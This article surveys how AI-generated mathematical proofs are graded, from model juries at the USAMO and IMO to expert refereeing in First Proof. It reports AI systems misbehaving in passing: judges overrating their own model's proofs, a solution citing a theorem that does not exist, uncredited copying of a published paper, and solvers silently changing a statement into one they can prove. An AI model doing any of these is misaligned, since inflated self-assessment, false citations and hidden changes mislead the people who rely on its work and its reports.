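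### Entering models in the contest

The most direct way to compare models with students is to have the same graders mark both. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes how the MathArena team arranged this for the Putnam 2025, whose organizers accepted six sets of model-written solutions. Putnam graders mark every human script in a first round, then re-mark the top ones for consistency in a second. The same graders marked the models' solutions in the second round only, using the same marking schemes. They knew that AI had written these solutions, but not which system. The best set came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open model using the write-and-revise procedure from *DeepSeekMath-V2*. It scored 86%, enough for a place among the top three human participants.

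The organizers of the Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest for advanced students, accepted one set of AI-generated entries. They didn't tell the jury that some entries were AI-generated, in case knowing affected the marks.

This procedure avoids disputes like those over the IMO 2025 medals, because nobody can complain that the models faced a different standard. But it depends on the organizers' goodwill, and they accept only a few entries. A model released a month later is too late to be graded.

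### A jury of three models

For the USAMO 2026, the MathArena team built a grading procedure it could reuse for later models. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. Some drafts were so rigid that they excluded slight variations of valid approaches, and the team heavily revised most of the schemes by hand. Gemini also rewrote the proofs in a standard format.

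GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded each proof. They could run code, which helps with checking long calculations. If their scores were within one point of each other, the lowest became the grade, because the team had found LLM judges too generous. For example, scores of 7, 7 and 6 would give a 6.

If the scores are further apart, say 7, 7 and 3, each judge reads all three evaluations and scores the proof again. The lowest of the new scores counts. A judge that has found a real error doesn't need to convince the others, since the grade stays at 3 as long as it keeps its own score. The risk is that the other two talk it out of a valid objection. (Because of a bug, the 2026 run skipped this second round whenever the scores were within two points.)

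People then reviewed every proof. The table converts the published percentages into points out of 168, the maximum for a model's 24 proofs.

| Author of the proofs | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 as the only judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 160 | 160 | 161 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 125 | 124 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 78 | 79 |

The jury's totals are always within one point of the reviewed totals. Errors in opposite directions could cancel in a total, but *Beyond Benchmarks* also reports that the jury and the reviewers gave almost every proof the same score.

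On these totals, GPT-5.4 alone did as well as the jury, but the team could not have known this in advance. Each of the other two judges, used alone, would have given its own model about 20 points too many. Taking the lowest score limits the effect of a lenient judge without anyone having to identify it first.

A benchmark that kept the same rule while its judges improved would start to mark proofs too low. Suppose that all three judges are right on average and that their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of half a point. The lowest of their three scores would be about 0.4 points too low on average, which is 6% of the maximum.

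The human review was also not fully independent, because the reviewers read the judges' explanations to save time. On the two geometry problems, which made up a third of the exam, many models had written pages of algebra, so the team assumed that the three judges had together found every relevant issue. The reviewers mainly checked that similar issues received similar deductions. If all three judges missed an error in one of those proofs, the final grade probably didn't account for it either. Agreement between the jury and the reviewers on these problems therefore partly reflects the reviewers' reliance on the jury.

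### Anthropic's panel at the IMO

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a grading procedure for the IMO 2026 that used much less human work. A model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked the schemes against public solutions. Opus 5 wrote four proofs for each problem without any tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview judged each proof separately, and a proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it.

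The panel accepted all 24 proofs. Human experts then graded one proof per problem, always the first in the packet. Fixing the choice in advance prevents a company from sending the experts its most convincing proofs. Each of the six graded proofs received 7 points, so Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42, above the gold cutoff of 29.

Anthropic writes that the experts followed the IMO rubric. The IMO's marking schemes are confidential, so "the rubric" may mean only the 0–7 scale. The card does not name the experts or give the number who read each proof.

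Six perfect marks are good evidence that Opus 5 can solve these problems, but weaker evidence about the other 18 proofs. Even if 40% of the proofs the panel accepted were flawed, six drawn at random would all be sound about 5% of the time.

The test also can't show how often the panel accepts wrong proofs, since nobody identified any wrong proofs in it. A panel that accepted every proof would have produced the same result. Two of the panel's members, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were the lenient judges on the USAMO. Requiring a unanimous verdict helps only if the third judge is stricter or the lenient ones overlook different errors.

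A separate panel of models also overrated NVIDIA's proofs of Problems 3 and 6 at the same contest, so this is a real concern. Opus 5 probably did solve both problems, because the human experts read one proof of each.

### Is olympiad grading nearly solved?

The evidence that language models can grade proofs accurately is stronger than it was a year ago. On the USAMO 2025, the best judge that Petrov and colleagues tried gave OpenAI's models 8.5 points too many out of 42, about a fifth of the maximum. On the USAMO 2026, GPT-5.4's grades were off by at most one point out of 168 for each of the three models in the table.

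Strong solvers don't fully explain this improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 lost more than half of its points, so the judges had plenty of flawed proofs to find. GPT-5.4 also scored 95% as a solver, so it could work out most of the problems itself before judging another model's attempt. Much of the remaining human work doesn't grow with the number of models, because once people have corrected six marking schemes, judges can use them to grade every later solver.

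The 72 proofs behind the table cover only six problems. A badly worded line in one problem's marking scheme affects the grade of every proof of that problem, so the proofs are closer to six independent tests than to 72.

Agreement also rises when solvers improve, even if judges don't, because a lenient judge then has fewer wrong proofs to accept. A judge with a near-perfect record on strong models may therefore still grade poorly on a hard problem that most of them fail.

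Subtle errors are the other weak point. Ospanov and colleagues tested single models as judges on proofs with planted errors. Even with a reference solution and a human-written grading scheme, the judges stayed below the experts' level of agreement. A jury of different models might do better, but it would still have trouble with an error that every member misses.

An automated jury with carefully corrected grading schemes is already good enough for measuring an average score on a new olympiad, since human review hardly changes the result. The evidence doesn't yet support trusting its grade on a single proof, especially the first claimed solution of a problem that other models can't solve.

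### Refereeing research proofs

First Proof began in February 2026 without formal grading. Its organizers published ten research problems and let mathematicians discuss the proposed solutions on a message board. Some of the solutions soon turned out to be almost impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the stricter procedure that the team used in June. The team itself ran four AI systems on ten new problems. The people who wrote the problems had unpublished solutions of at most eight pages. *Nature* called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

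Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions. Two or three of them read each solution, which was labeled with a random animal name instead of the system's name. They chose among four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. The editors then combined the reports on each solution into one decision, and the first two verdicts counted as a pass.

Whether a flawed proof passes depends on whether it needs minor or major revisions, so the editors gave the referees a practical test for telling them apart. A gap is minor if the referee is confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and the referee would not need to see the correction. Olympiad graders instead consider how much of the proof remains after a repair.

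The systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times and check or combine their work. The harnesses were ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University; Moonshot, from UCLA; and Momus, from Princeton.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
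| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil received passing grades on six problems. Server errors kept it from producing anything for a seventh, but Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved that one too, since its base model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did. This is why reports gave the best score as six or seven.

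The table leaves out the time grading takes. Thirty people working for two days is 60 days of expert time, or about twelve hours per solution at eight hours a day, compared with roughly 20 minutes for an olympiad proof. Even so, the meeting was much faster than peer review, which takes half a year or more for a typical proof, according to Scientific American.

### What the referees caught

Many of the failed solutions went wrong at the hardest step, where the solver cited a result instead of proving it. On the geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved and attributed it to one of Guth's papers, which contains no such result. One referee wrote that the solution "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

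A false citation can be harder to catch when the cited result exists. In a problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to show that a system has at most one long-run equilibrium. It cited a real result but claimed that the result guarantees a property everywhere. The result guarantees it only *almost* everywhere, which allows exceptions of total probability zero, and the whole difficulty of the problem is in handling those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

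Other solutions were correct but took ideas without credit. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about Möbius bands followed a published paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, almost line by line in places. It reused the paper's labels but never cited the paper. A journal would probably have rejected a human author's submission for this. First Proof gave the solution "minor revisions" because its rules did not allow a lower verdict for bad citations or exposition if the proof was correct and comprehensible.

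One problem had no complete answer to compare with. Take weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ that are not negative and add up to 1, and keep each one independently with probability $p$. The question is for which $p$ the kept weights always satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{total kept weight}\ge p]\ge p.$$

The inequality fails for two equal weights when $p$ is between ½ and 1, because the total reaches $p$ only if both weights are kept, which has probability $p^2<p$. Three equal weights give a similar counterexample for every $p$ between ⅓ and ½. The authors suspect that the inequality holds for all $p\le\tfrac13$, but their solution proves it only for $p\le10^{-46}$.

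ProofCouncil found the counterexamples and proved the inequality for $p=1/k$ for every positive integer $k$, and for $p=2/k$ with $k\ge6$. The second family appears to be new. But ProofCouncil missed the link to a known conjecture about sums of numbers, which is the main idea of the authors' solution. A marking scheme based on that solution would have given no credit for the new family. ProofCouncil's solution passed because all three referees recommended minor revisions.

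### When referees disagreed

The editors' summaries describe a few disagreements between referees. The two referees of ProofCouncil's solution to the first problem, in computability theory, agreed about the mathematics but differed over how much the writing mattered. One asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other called the proof essentially flawless, apart from a misleading overview in the middle.

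A second dispute concerned a problem about matroids, structures that generalize the idea of linear independence. ProofCouncil's proof depended on a "fact" for which it cited two papers, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on this fact and came to believe that it is probably true, but that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection, and the editors rejected it.

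Neither disagreement affected the number of passes, because both options were on the same side of the pass mark each time. That is encouraging, but Abouzaid and colleagues don't report an agreement rate like the 90.4% from the Open Proof Corpus. The referees also met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

### Separate scores and negative marks

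In the June round, a verdict of "minor revisions" could mean a small mathematical gap or a correct proof with uncredited sources. For the October round, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) replaced the single verdict with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. About thirty reviewers graded anonymized solutions from five systems over two days at Carnegie Mellon University.

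The organizers also introduced negative marks, so that a wrong answer would score worse than no answer. If a correct proof earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, for example, a system should submit a proof only when its chance of being right is above one half. Negative marks also save expert time, since every wrong proof in June needed at least two readers. One of the five systems, Anthropic's Siege, left some problems unanswered.

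ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The only system built on a model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 to run, and reviewers found major errors in everything it submitted.

A count of correct proofs leaves out the quality of citations and exposition, which are scored separately. First Proof reports that reviewers found ProofCouncil's citations adequate on only seven problems, and that a third of its solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

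Running GPT-6 Astra cost less than $4 per problem, but grading its solutions required much more expert time. Thirty reviewers worked for two days to grade at most 50 solutions, which is more than a day of expert time per solution.

### Can research mathematics follow the olympiads?

A research benchmark can provide a reference solution. First Proof had one for every problem and had a specialist check each of them. A marking scheme is harder to write because its writers need to know the main routes to the result. In June, AI systems solved three of the ten problems with arguments unlike the authors'. One of these problems was to find a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, meaning a description of what they count. Three systems gave three different correct answers, none of which matched the authors'. The referees could rank them only by how natural they seemed.

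Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a grader without a reference solution could first write an outline of the expected proof and compare the submission with it. This might work for an olympiad problem that the grader can solve, but for a new theorem, the grader would have to do much of the research itself, and an outline with a hidden gap could make a proof with the same gap look sound.

Checking citations may be easier to automate, since a model with access to the literature can look up a quoted proposition. But the harnesses in the June test already tried to check their citations, and false ones still got through. Looking up a source is also not always enough. In the matroid dispute, the referees found that the cited papers did not contain the claimed fact, but they still had to work out whether it was true and how hard it would be to prove.

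Some research benchmarks avoid judging written proofs. FrontierMath Erdős and MathArena's ArXivLean accept only proofs in Lean. ArXivLean is a set of 41 theorems from recent papers, on which the best model in May 2026, GPT-5.5, succeeded 17% of the time. The statements in BrokenArXiv are all false, so the LLM judge only has to decide whether the solver claims a proof, and the MathArena team found it almost perfectly accurate at this. A solver that changes the statement into something it can prove, without saying so, gets at most half the points. BrokenArXiv's grading is therefore reliable, but a solver can earn full marks without proving anything.
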